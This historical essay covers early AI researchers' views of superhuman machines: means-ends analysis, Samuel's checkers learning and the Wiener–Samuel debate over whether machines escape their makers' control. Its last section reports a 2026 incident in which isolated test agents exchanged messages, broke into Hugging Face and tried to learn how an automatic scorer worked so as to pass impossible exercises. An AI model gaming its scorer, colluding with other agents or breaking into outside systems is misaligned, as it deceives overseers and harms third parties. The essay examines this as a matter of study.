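# Servants, partners, successors and keepers: how early AI researchers pictured life beside superhuman machines, 1956 to 1980

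## Who was writing about superhuman machines between 1956 and 1980?

Artificial intelligence is the field that tries to make computers do things that would count as intelligent if a person did them. It took its name from a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Within a few years, several of its founders expected machines to overtake people in general intelligence, some within their own lifetimes. A superhuman machine outperforms people across most intellectual work, whereas a checkers program that beats the person who wrote it is better only at checkers. Most researchers who wrote about living beside superhuman machines described a future they thought tolerable or even good. They pictured the machine as a servant, a partner, a successor or a keeper, and the four pictures differ in whose aims would govern the result.

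### The workshop and the people

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) wanted ten men to work for two months on the conjecture that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". Their seven topics included self-improvement, which they thought a truly intelligent machine would probably carry out. Their three sentences on that topic do not mention the people who would have to live with the improved machine.

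The summer produced little joint research. John McCarthy, in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), recalled that the Rockefeller Foundation gave half of the $15,000 he had asked for, that most people came for short periods that did not always overlap, and that those already working on AI mainly carried on as before. Only two parties had results from working programs. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had one that proved theorems in logic, and Arthur Samuel had one that learned checkers. But four of the participants went on to build three of the largest university AI laboratories, as the college's newspaper, The Dartmouth (2023), points out. McCarthy built his at Stanford, Marvin Minsky at MIT, and Newell and Simon at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. From the early 1960s the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funded much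 of their work and, according to Skinner (2012) in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, left them remarkably free in how they spent the money.

Simon had studied how people in organizations make decisions before he worked with computers, and he later won the Nobel prize in economics. Newell, a physics graduate, came to Carnegie from the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force. McCarthy thought Newell deserved to be called the first computer-based AI professional. Minsky had written his doctoral thesis on networks of artificial nerve cells. McCarthy, a mathematician, chose the name "artificial intelligence" and invented the programming language Lisp. Samuel worked at IBM, where he taught a computer to play checkers well enough to beat him consistently.

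Three more researchers came from different backgrounds. Edward Fredkin, at MIT, was known by 1960 for "trie memory", a branching scheme for storing and finding information. Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker who moved into genetics and then computing, led the work on machine intelligence at Edinburgh. Hans Moravec, the youngest, spent the 1970s as a graduate student at Stanford, building a cart that steered itself by camera.

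These eight count as AI researchers because they built programs or machines meant to be intelligent, or ran laboratories that did. Simon and Newell preferred the term "complex information processing", according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon*. But in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, Rodney Brooks (2018) quotes a March 1956 statement in which they described a large part of their own work as artificial intelligence.

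Three other writers worked near the field. I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, speculated about machines designing better machines. In 1965 he gave the name "ultraintelligent machine" to one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Norbert Wiener, also a mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and gave some of the period's best-known warnings about automatic devices. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist, is the hardest to classify. His own programme was for people and computers to think together, but in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) wrote of "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence", counting himself among them. From 1962 he headed the ARPA office that funded AI.

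### Forecasts with dates on them

On 14 November 1957 Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The text, joint work with Newell, appeared the next year as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Its subject was management. Operations research, the mathematical study of how to run things, could deal with problems that came in numbers and had a known method of solution. Executives mostly faced the other sort, such as how to word a sick-leave policy. Simon and Newell argued that programs which searched by rules of thumb would soon reach these problems too, and they made four predictions for the following ten years:

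- a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

The long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) show that the speech went much further than the list. Simon told the diners that there were already machines in the world "that think, that learn, and that create", and that in "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He also warned that there were still very few successful programs of this kind. The mathematician Richard Bellman was unimpressed. His reply in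 the same journal, *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, opened with the mock rule "Never make negative predictions" for anyone hoping to become a prophet with honor.

Chess is the easiest of the four predictions to check. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the speech, and Simon acknowledged being off by a factor of four, according to the encyclopedia entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*. The other three are harder to judge, because nobody had defined what would make a theorem important or how many critics had to like the music. When a philosopher wrote to ask where the chess prediction had appeared, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and added that in the same position he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about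 chess*).

Simon's other famous forecast was that machines would be able to do any human job within twenty years. People usually date it to his *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), but Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts back to their original texts for the foundation Open Philanthropy, dates the sentence to 1960. He also found that Simon went straight on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs needing flexible handling of rough surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face service. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had fully human-level machines in mind.

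That may concede too much. Comparative advantage depends on who is *relatively* better at what. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) uses the textbook case of a manager who may be better than the secretary at both of their jobs and still do well to leave the secretarial work to the secretary. So Simon could consistently hold that a machine would be able to do any job and that people would still have jobs. The context shows that he was not predicting universal idleness, but his claim about what machines could do remains about as sweeping as it sounds, and it was wrong whether one counts the twenty years from 1960 or from 1965.

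Minsky's forecasts from the same decade were looser. In 1961 he said, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence," and added that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. Three years later he told *Fortune* that a computer might hold a reasonable conversation in ten years, or in five with hard work, but that "if we loaf, we may never have it". The same article, Burck (1964), *Will the computer outwit man?*, reports his prediction that in thirty years computers would in many ways be smarter than men. In 1967 he wrote more firmly that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm. A generation later a machine had beaten the chess champion, but machines were still far from holding an ordinary conversation. When Minsky died in 2016, they had not surpassed people in general intelligence.

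In 1962 Good guessed that a machine able to take over the hardest problems of science would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

Not everyone in the field shared the founders' views. Michie reported a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Of these, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty, and 42% in more than fifty. Muehlhauser dates the peak of optimism to between 1956 and about 1973, after which few experts discussed such machines as a medium-term prospect. By the later 1970s the field had grown wary of predicting when superhuman machines would arrive. In the 1960s, though, readers who believed Minsky or Simon had reason to expect these machines in their lifetimes, and so to ask what living with them would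 be like.

### Four images and three dangers

The researchers pictured superhuman machines in four roles. A servant follows people's instructions and has no aims except those derived from them. If asked for a delivery route, for example, it works one out. A partner shares the intellectual work while people set the aims and judge the results, as when a chemist proposes a mechanism and the computer tests it against the data. A successor is humanity's descendant and takes over its leading role, for instance by carrying on science and exploration in our place. A keeper holds power over people and looks after them, as an owner looks after a cat.

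Each of these images counts as benign if its author presents it as acceptable or welcome, though a reader may well find the life of a cat less appealing than the author did. Human aims are still the ones that count when the machine is a servant or partner, but when it is a successor or keeper, everything depends on the machine's aims. An author who calls that outcome good is therefore assuming something about those aims, whether or not the author says so.

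Dangerous machines also need to be divided into two kinds, hostile and misdirected, which the literature of the time did not distinguish. Burck's article opens with the sorcerer's apprentice, who almost drowned his world, and Frankenstein's monster, who tortured and destroyed his creator, and treats both as expressions of one ancient fear. The monster is the model of a hostile machine, one that aims to harm or dominate people. The apprentice's enchanted broom bears nobody ill will, but it was told to fetch water and keeps fetching it while the house floods. It is the model of a misdirected machine, which carries out its instructions exactly when those instructions differ from what the person wants.

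An indifferent machine has aims that take no account of people, wherever those aims came from, so any harm it does is a side effect. For example, a machine running a power station might warm the river until the town downstream has nothing fit to drink, because none of its aims concern the town. Indifference differs from misdirection, which is a gap between what someone orders and what they want, though a single machine can show both. Neither requires malice, so a writer of the period who shows that computers cannot hate has ruled out a malicious creation like Frankenstein's monster, but not a misdirected or indifferent machine.

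### What the surviving texts can bear

Researchers in the field almost always discussed life with superhuman machines in texts about other subjects. Licklider concedes "dominance in the distant future of cerebration" to machines in the middle of one paragraph, in a paper otherwise about sharing computer time, organizing memory, and input and output. Simon's twenty-year claim is in an essay on whether machines would manage the corporation, written for a volume marking the tenth anniversary of Carnegie's business school. His fuller thoughts on human dignity also come from writing on automation and management. Minsky's 1967 forecast is on the second page of a textbook on the theory of computation.

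A large advantage of these technical papers and management lectures is that the author chose the words and agreed to their publication. The surrounding argument also survives, so readers can check what purpose a striking sentence served in it. Such a sentence can still mislead when quoted alone, as Simon's did.

Magazine journalism needs to be read with more care. Burck paraphrases much of Samuel's view in his article, and the line that man, as the great originator, "will necessarily be on top" has no quotation marks around it in *Fortune*. It may be a fair summary, but it is weak evidence for how Samuel would have put it. The question in the title, whether the computer would outwit man, also came from the magazine, not the researchers. The weakest evidence is a forecast that *Life* magazine attributed to Minsky in 1970 and that he denied having made.

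Pamela McCorduck's popular history *Machines Who Think* (1979) draws on long interviews with the field's founders, which makes it valuable for their opinions but less reliable for when they first held them. The same is true of memoirs. Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy, when he set up his Stanford project in 1963, aimed to have a fully intelligent machine within ten years, which Moravec thought had seemed plausible at the time. In 1977, McCarthy's own estimate was anything from five to 500 years. The two accounts are compatible if McCarthy changed his mind, but the first rests on the word of Moravec, who was a boy in 1963. Minsky later recalled having shared McCarthy's caution around 1970, but the earliest statement of it by Minsky that Muehlhauser could find dates from 1981. McCarthy began his account of Dartmouth by saying that he had consulted no documents and interviewed nobody, and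 that the job needed a historian.

Silence about danger is the hardest evidence to interpret. If a paper on computer memory never mentions dangerous machines, we cannot conclude that its author considered the danger and dismissed it, because the subject gave no occasion to raise it. The omission is more informative when an author described the future relation between people and machines and still left the danger out.

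## What did it mean for a program of that period to have a goal?

When Newell, Simon or Samuel wrote that a program had a goal, they meant something specific in its instructions. In the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Newell and Simon built with Shaw in the late 1950s, a goal was a description of a desired situation, which the program compared with the present one. In Samuel's checkers program, it was a test for whether the game was won, together with a numerical rating for positions where the game was still undecided. A person supplied the goal in both cases, and neither program had anything resembling a desire. The founders had these programs as working examples when they wrote about far more capable machines.

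### The General Problem Solver

Newell and Simon's earlier program could only prove theorems in logic. Their *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) describes GPS, which kept its method of solving problems separate from the facts about any one subject. To try GPS on a new kind of problem, a researcher had to describe the current state and the desired state, list the operators (the actions that turn one state into another), and provide a table showing which operators reduce which kinds of difference between states. In logic, the states were formulas and the operators were rules for rewriting them. If the current formula had an "and" where the desired one had an "or", the table listed the rules that exchange the two.

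The program then went through a cycle:

1. Compare the current state with the desired state. If they match, stop.
2. If they differ, pick out a difference.
3. Look up an operator that reduces differences of that kind.
4. If the operator can be used now, use it and go back to step 1 with the new state.
5. If something prevents its use, make removing the obstacle a subgoal, and start again at step 1 with that subgoal as the desired state.

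When one approach failed, the program tried another operator. Newell and Simon called the method means-ends analysis. Their book *Human Problem Solving* (1972) illustrates it with a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference between the present situation and the desired one is distance, and a car reduces distance, but the car has a flat battery.

| What the parent wants now | Difference | Operator | Obstacle |
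|---|---|---|---|
| The son at nursery school | Distance | Drive the car | The battery is flat |
| A car that runs | A new battery | Have a repair shop fit one | The shop does not know about the problem |
| A shop that knows | Communication | Telephone | None |

The parent phones the shop, the shop fits the battery, and the parent drives to school. The phone call becomes a goal only because it helps the parent get the battery, which is needed for the drive, and once the shop has answered there is no further reason to phone. Every subgoal in GPS depended in this way on the goal that a researcher had typed in. The program had no procedure for assessing whether that goal was worth reaching. GPS solved problems in logic and puzzles such as ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river, but it never dealt with cars.

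Psychologists took means-ends analysis seriously as an account of human thinking. Three decades later, in *Problem Solving and Learning*, Anderson (1993) still thought it could serve as a general description of the structure of human cognition, though it needed an addition to explain how people get better with practice. Samuel's program had been built to show improvement with practice.

### Samuel's checkers program

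A checkers program that could follow every line of play to the end would need only one test. Samuel's 1959 paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* gave it as "Is the machine still in the game?", a phrase he took from McCarthy. A side loses when it cannot move, and the program checked for that separately. But the program could not search every line to the end, so it usually looked at least three moves ahead, scored the resulting positions, and worked backwards, assuming the opponent would always choose the reply worst for the machine.

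The score was a weighted sum. Each term measured one feature of the board, such as how many pieces or how much freedom of movement the machine had compared with its opponent, and each term had a weight for its importance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights are 8 for pieces, 4 for mobility and 2 for control of the center:

score = 8 × (piece advantage) + 4 × (mobility advantage) + 2 × (center advantage)

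In position A, the machine is one piece up, one point behind in mobility and even in the center, so the position scores 8 − 4 = 4. In position B, the pieces are even and the machine is one point ahead in both mobility and the center, so the position scores 4 + 2 = 6. The program steers towards B. If learning then cuts the weight on mobility from 4 to 2, A scores 6 and B scores 4, and the program steers towards A instead, even though its task hasn't changed.

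To find better weights, the program compared the score it had given a position with the score it got by looking ahead from the next position. If the later score was higher, the first had been too low, and the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in its favor; if it was lower, the program gave them less. It used 16 terms at a time from a list of 38, replaced those that seemed unimportant, and practiced against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed during each game. In an early series of 28 games, at least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point. Two of them returned to the top of the list with their signs reversed, so the program now avoided what it had earlier sought. By the end, its play was approaching the level of "a better-than-average player".

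Learning never changed the piece-advantage term in Samuel's checkers program. The program computed the term separately and always counted having more pieces than the opponent as good. Samuel gave two reasons for this, one of them in a footnote.

The first was that the term determined which game the program was playing. With its sign reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. Samuel therefore called the sign "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task", which the experimenter had to set. If someone reversed it by mistake, practice would not correct the error. The program would just get better at giving its pieces away, because practice improved play only by the standard already in place.

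Samuel had argued that the closer the present score came to the score found by looking ahead, the better the program would play. In the footnote, he pointed out a "logical fallacy" in this argument. The program might keep only terms that never change, such as a count of the squares on the board. The count would be the same ten moves later, so the scoring would be perfect by the learning method's measure. But every legal move would get the same score, and nothing in the scoring would favor winning over losing. Keeping the piece term in the sum prevented this.

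Even with correct scores, the program could fail to win. With two kings against one, nearly every line of play eventually led to a winning position, so the scores did not favor the shortest one. Samuel gave the program what he called a sense of direction by shrinking scores slightly for each extra move. This made it delay when it was behind and hurry when it was ahead, which a spectator might have mistaken for eagerness. Several of his earlier attempts at learning had failed because they lacked this adjustment.

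### Neisser's objection and Simon's reply

Ulric Neisser, a psychologist who had studied pattern recognition with the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge, thought that programs like these differed fundamentally from human thinkers. His 1963 *Science* article, *The Imitation of Man by Machine*, made three central points, which Simon (1967) quoted in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*: human thinking belongs to a "cumulative process of growth and development", it begins in close association with emotions and never entirely loses that connection, and almost everything people do serves several motives at once. Neisser found all three features conspicuously absent from existing or contemplated programs.

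Simon accepted this description of existing programs and agreed that most of them seemed to be driven by a single top-level goal. He explained why with the example of a program for walking to the 1400 block of a street. It calls a smaller program for walking one block, which calls others for stepping with the left foot and then the right. Each step runs because a higher-level program called it, so the whole looks "single-minded". But hunger or a sudden movement can interrupt whatever a person is doing, and a speaker who is trying to inform an audience may also be hoping to impress it.

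Simon answered that a machine doing one thing at a time could still serve many goals. The simplest way was a queue, in which a new goal waits until the program has finished with the current one. This works only if the goals together take up a small part of the available time and each enters the queue early enough, as hunger must begin well before starvation. The program also needs ways to stop working on a goal, and Simon listed four: it has reached the goal, it has found something good enough, its time has run out, or everything it knows how to try has failed.

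A single goal could also contain several requirements. Simon's example was a gentleman who satisfies his hunger by dressing for dinner and eating, with knife and fork, roast beef that has been cooked and legally obtained. Simon saw no need to single out one of these conditions as the real goal, since one could as well say that the man's goal was to dine in his dinner jacket. To choose a single move, chess programs already weighed the safety of their pieces, control of the center and the opponent's freedom of movement.

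But a queue can't handle an emergency such as an oncoming car. Simon therefore added an interrupt mechanism, a second process that monitors for urgent events while the main program runs and can suspend it when one occurs. Nearby danger, a bodily need or an alarming thought could each trigger it. He thought much of what people call emotional behavior was this mechanism at work. He also used it to explain why emotion fades with skill. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, but a practiced cyclist has made staying upright part of the task and can go on talking.

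The reply is strongest on the third point, that people have many motives. It shows that nothing about computers forces a program to pursue only one aim, and Simon could fairly blame much of the single-mindedness of existing programs on the oversimplified aims programmers had given them. But he described how a mind could hold several aims without explaining how it came to have them or how it should settle a lasting conflict between two. A queue can put aims in order, but it can't determine how much of one to give up for another.

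Simon answered only part of the objection about emotion. He treated emotion as an interruption, which is an event, while Neisser had written of a connection that is always there. Simon largely set aside subjective feelings, and said in a footnote that his theory probably did not cover the intense emotion people may feel while listening to music. He left the question of growth to another paper.

In *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) credited Simon with helping to lay the subject's foundations, but argued that existing theories still needed extending to cope with the complexity of human motives. They also held that people have several independent sources of motivation, so no single top-level goal can explain what a person does. Neisser's third point, made nearly thirty years earlier, was close to this, but Beaudoin and Sloman were themselves trying to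 design such an agent.

### McCarthy on machines that want

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), McCarthy asked when engineers and users were entitled to say, as they already did, that a program knew or wanted something. He argued that ascribing a belief or a want to a machine is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand the machine, predict what it will do or repair it.

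McCarthy chose a thermostat as his test case because it is simple. One can credit it with three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot, or all right. One would not credit it with beliefs about other subjects, such as who won the battle of Waterloo. He conceded that nobody needs this language to understand a thermostat, so the ascription is legitimate but not very useful. It becomes useful with programs whose workings are too complicated to follow in detail. An opponent of Samuel's program can make a good prediction without reading its code by saying that it wants to trade pieces because it is ahead.

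The philosopher John Searle attacked the example a year later in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He took it as a basic fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, and argued that a theory of the mind that could not distinguish them had failed. The objection is serious if the question is whether a machine has a mind, but it matters less to someone who has to live beside the machine, because the program will take an undefended piece whether or not it really wants to. The wants McCarthy ascribed to machines are summaries of their behavior. We can use them to predict what a machine will probably do next in familiar conditions, but not whether it will still do so once it is much more capable.

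### From these programs to a superhuman machine

Samuel's checkers program is good evidence that skill and purpose can be independent, since the same learning method could have taught it either to win or to lose. So a machine need not acquire sensible aims merely by becoming more competent. But one checkers program cannot establish how often a machine that understood what its makers had meant would be skilled and still lack sensible aims.

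The programs also worked where goals were unusually easy to write down. Samuel chose checkers partly because it has definite rules, a definite goal and a measure of progress known to point in the right direction. He said that many economically important problems lack definite rules. Someone who asks a machine to run a city well has no measure like the piece count in checkers to hold fixed.

The parent with the flat battery could also steal one from a neighbor's car. That would remove the difference just as well, and nothing in means-ends analysis rules it out. GPS would never have proposed it unless someone had put theft in its table of operators. Simon's gentleman avoids stolen beef because buying it legally is one of his requirements, and a similar requirement would rule out stealing the battery, if somebody thought of it in advance. Forgetting the requirement does no harm when the table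 of operators is short, but a machine that could invent its own operators would need requirements to cover actions its makers had never imagined.

These programs offer no evidence about a machine's attitude to its own future. GPS, as its makers used it, could not form a subgoal of staying switched on, because none of its operators had anything to do with the computer it ran on. According to Burck, Samuel scoffed at the idea of a machine with a will of its own, and his experience gave him little reason to think otherwise. His program listed its twelve leading terms at frequent intervals, and he could restore earlier weights by hand when the learning went wrong. The program could not represent this change, let alone prefer that he not make it.

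## Why did some researchers think a superhuman machine would stay a servant?

Samuel expected machines to outperform people at most mental work. He thought they would still obey people because he believed a computer gets all its aims from those who program it. He made this argument in *Science* in September 1960, in reply to an article Wiener had published there in May, and was still defending it more than twenty years later. Their disagreement was partly about Samuel's own checkers program.

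### Wiener's warning

Wiener (1960) began *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* with a common saying about computers: nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. People took this to mean that a machine's makers could step in at any time and change what it was doing. Wiener rejected both the saying and this reassuring conclusion.

Wiener allowed that people might, in principle, come to understand every element of a machine's behavior "sooner or later", but he worried that they might understand it too late. Machines work far faster than people, so a machine may finish its task before anyone understands how it went about it, just as a car may hit the wall before a slow driver brakes. The power to stop a machine is also useless to someone who does not know that it is time to use it. Wiener compared this with locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the patient's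 muscles may be sound but he cannot stand, because he can no longer sense the position of his body.

Wiener's evidence that machines could get ahead of their makers was an IBM checkers program. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat Samuel, who had programmed it, and people who had played against it found it original. Wiener concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. This overstates what had happened, because Samuel could still switch the program off or reset its weights, and only a game was at stake.

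Wiener also thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. They would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that won on points but destroyed the country. In a more modest example, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. When people cannot interrupt a machine in time, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

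Wiener also compared the machine with a slave. He thought slavery was self-contradictory as well as cruel, because the owner wants a slave to be both intelligent enough to help and subservient, and nobody can be completely both. He supposed that many clever Greek philosophers must have controlled the less intelligent Romans who owned them. As machines improved, he thought, people would come closer to the catastrophe predicted by the Victorian writer Samuel Butler, in which machines dominate them.

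The comparison with a Greek slave is weaker than the rest of the article. A slave had wishes of his own and used his wits to get what he wanted. Samuel's program had no such wishes, and getting better at checkers did not give it any. Still, part of the paradox applies even to a servant without wishes. A Roman who cannot follow his slave's reasoning can only take the advice or refuse it, and if the advice is usually good, he will end up taking nearly all of it. Obedience is also a problem because carrying out an order well requires some judgment about what the person meant, and a servant who uses that judgment will sometimes depart from the literal order. The sorcerer's apprentice's broom caused trouble because it never did. Samuel thought that a computer could only be docile, while Good, writing five years later, made the machine's docility a condition of his forecast.

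### Samuel's reply

Samuel's answer appeared on 16 September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints its central passage. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have, he said, are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer has specified. He argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines.

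Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes a fuller version of Samuel's statement, with the words "Wiener to the contrary" in the middle of the claim about what comes out of a machine. So Samuel was deliberately reasserting the saying that Wiener had begun by rejecting. A newspaper reported in a headline that year that IBM's experts saw no threat to man's world from electronic brains. IBM had commercial reasons to want the public reassured, but Samuel's argument has to be judged on its premises.

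If machines have no will, they cannot resent their owners, and the comparison with the Greek slave loses much of its force, which helps Samuel's case. But the broom, the bottle factory and the war machine do their damage without a will, and a machine with no wishes also has no wish to spare anybody. Neisser drew this conclusion in Burck's article. He said people expect a human decision maker to do the right thing even in unexpected circumstances, whereas a computer can be counted on only in situations its programmer anticipated. He thought this mattered little in technical work and a great deal in military or moral decisions.

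Samuel's choice between magic and illusion was also a weaker objection than he supposed, because some of his colleagues were willing to accept the illusion. Newell and Simon held that people and computers were equally determinate, because genes programmed people at birth and experience programmed them afterward. On that view, either people have no wills or a mechanical system can have one. Samuel would then have had to explain what people have that an equally capable machine must lack.

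His second premise, that nothing comes out which has not been put in, is true only in the sense that a computer's output follows from its program and data, which Wiener did not dispute. A programmer can write instructions without knowing what they will produce, just as Euclid's axioms imply theorems he never thought of. When Samuel lost to his checkers program, its winning moves followed from instructions he had written, but he had not foreseen those moves, or he would have played differently.

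In *Fortune*, Samuel explained these defeats by saying that the machine had a perfect memory, great accuracy and enormous speed. In a few seconds it could carry out "a detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a person years. He meant this to show that the machine was not really superior to man. But it also describes Wiener's problem rather well, because a person who needs years to check an analysis cannot correct it while the machine is acting on it.

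Wiener returned to the subject in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book about religion and machines with a preface dated August 1963. He asked there whether a creator can play a significant game with his own creature. In the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, the Devil gets all his power from God and still contends with God for human souls. If God is all-powerful, as orthodox belief holds, the contest can only be a sham. But Wiener pointed out that a more limited creator might really lose, and that the inventor of a game-playing machine is such a creator. Samuel, for example, lost to his own program even though he had supplied everything in it.

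### Aims derived from other aims

Samuel's reply depends mostly on the words "derived from these". A programmer may not accept every aim that a machine derives from the programmer's own aims, though it is natural to suppose that they would. In logic, anything validly derived from true premises is also true, but aims don't work this way. Someone who wants an end may not want every means to it, and a means can do more harm than the end does good.

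One of Wiener's fairy tales illustrates the point better than his factory example. In "The Monkey's Paw", by W. W. Jacobs, a father uses a magic talisman to wish for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the son has died in the machinery and that the company is offering the family £200 as consolation. The father wanted the money, but he would have refused at once if someone had told him beforehand how he would get it.

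A researcher could have checked GPS's short table of operators for anything of this kind, but such checks become harder as the rules for deriving aims grow more complicated. Samuel expected them to grow very complicated. He told *Fortune* that programs would instruct machines to modify their own rules, and then to modify the way they modified them, and that one machine would program another, or even design and build a more powerful one. The final aims would still descend from the programmer's, but the programmer would not have seen them, much as a parliament that sets up a ministry has not read the orders given by the inspectors the ministry appoints.

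Samuel answered that the machine could do none of these things until people had shown it how, which would require a still greater understanding on their part. His confidence that the machine would remain a servant therefore depended on people's knowledge keeping pace with its abilities. Wiener had made almost the same demand in 1960, when he wrote that understanding of machines should develop in step with their performance. He thought people might fail to meet this demand, while Samuel treated meeting it as a precondition for building the machine.

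### Samuel's later defenses

In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for a social science journal, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". The threat he had in mind was at least partly unemployment, which he expected AI to reduce. He also wrote that people should "in all justice" delegate some problems to machines, as one might speak of relieving a colleague of drudgery.

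Samuel argued that machines would remain servants even if they became more capable than people. In a 1962 passage that he later quoted in the draft of a talk, *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going* (Samuel, 1983), he expected people to devise machines that could outperform them "in most forms of mental activity". He suspected that the computers of 1962 could already do so if people were clever enough to write the programs. Because he thought the limitation lay in people rather than machines, he concluded with what he called a paradox: to make machines that appear smarter than man, "man himself must be smarter than the machine".

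The paradox depends on using "smarter" in two ways. Samuel was worse than his program at checkers but knew far more than anyone else about how it learned. But a maker who knows how a machine learns may not know what it has learned, and without that can't predict what it will do. Nor does intelligence always need an intelligent maker. Natural selection, which Wiener described in *God and Golem* as a kind of learning by the race, produced the human brain without understanding anything. If people can set up a similar process on a computer, they may get a capable machine without the understanding Samuel relied on.

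Samuel came close to admitting this in 1964. According to Burck, he acknowledged one apparent exception to the rule that people would stay in control, which was that they might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain, and it might act independently of them. Researchers were already experimenting with networks of artificial nerve cells that automatically strengthened the connections that had led to success. The best known, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, had learned to recognize letters and numbers.

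Samuel thought the danger remote because too little was known about how the brain's cells connect. He put the chance of building a reasonable copy at about that of every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck added other people's estimate that a copy would cost more than a quintillion dollars, at 5 cents a cell and one cent a connection. That total is wrong, since Burck gives the brain 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, which would cost about $10 billion at those prices. Burck also noted that a machine might reproduce some of the brain's functions with far fewer cells. As a last defense, Samuel again relied on understanding, since he expected people's control over a mechanical brain to grow as they learned more about thinking.

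In January 1981 the mathematician P. R. Masani, who was editing Wiener's collected works, sent Samuel a paper that Wiener had written in the early 1950s. In it Wiener saw no great harm in computers and wrote that their dangers were only "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not those of an independent will. In comments written that March, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, found the paper level-headed and contrasted it with the article of 1960. He wrote that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and thought it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see his fears prove "largely unjustified".

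In the letter that went with his revised comments, Samuel (1981) told Masani that he had found it hard to differ so much from Wiener and still write a satisfactory review. Samuel had explained that Wiener was calm in the early 1950s partly because he thought computers would always be far simpler than brains. The gap in complexity had narrowed a good deal by 1981, but Samuel wrote in the revision that Wiener's conclusion was "still valid", presumably because he thought machines' lack of a will was enough to support it on its own.

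But the sentence he was endorsing still treats computers as dangerous, because they put human stupidity into effect. Wiener was still saying much the same in 1960 about bottle factories and war games. In another draft, Samuel accused those who followed Wiener of "flaying the computer for man's failings". It is fair to object to blaming a machine as if it had malice, but the complaint does not describe Wiener's article very well, since he advised people to be more careful about the purposes they gave their machines. The two men hardly differed on who would be responsible for a disaster, but they disagreed about whether people could rely on preventing one.

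The record up to 1981 could not settle the matter either, because Wiener's article had warned about machines that learn, and few of those existed yet. In 1983 Samuel complained that learning was still "not noticeable in AI systems", which he blamed on universities, sponsors and fashion. In the same talk he said that computers had no instinctive desires but were "obedient servants", which would learn if people told them to and told them how. He thought the difficulty was that nobody had yet worked out how to instruct them.

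By September 1984 he was less sure that Wiener had been wrong about the past. In *Comments on [53i], [53j], and [54c]* (1984), a note on three of Wiener's articles about automation, he wrote that some of the concerns had been unnecessary, "or perhaps it was his timely warnings that saved us". The articles were about factories and the economy, not machines escaping control.

### Agents that broke into Hugging Face

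Learning machines have since become capable enough for researchers to observe derived aims directly. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, on a set of hacking exercises. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although the exercises did not call for this. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine its records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

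The agents seemed to be trying to get a passing score. Many had exercises that were impossible to complete because of a mistake the test's designers had not noticed, so they looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. The agents believed it would check how each of them had arrived at its answer, but OpenAI was not running any such check.

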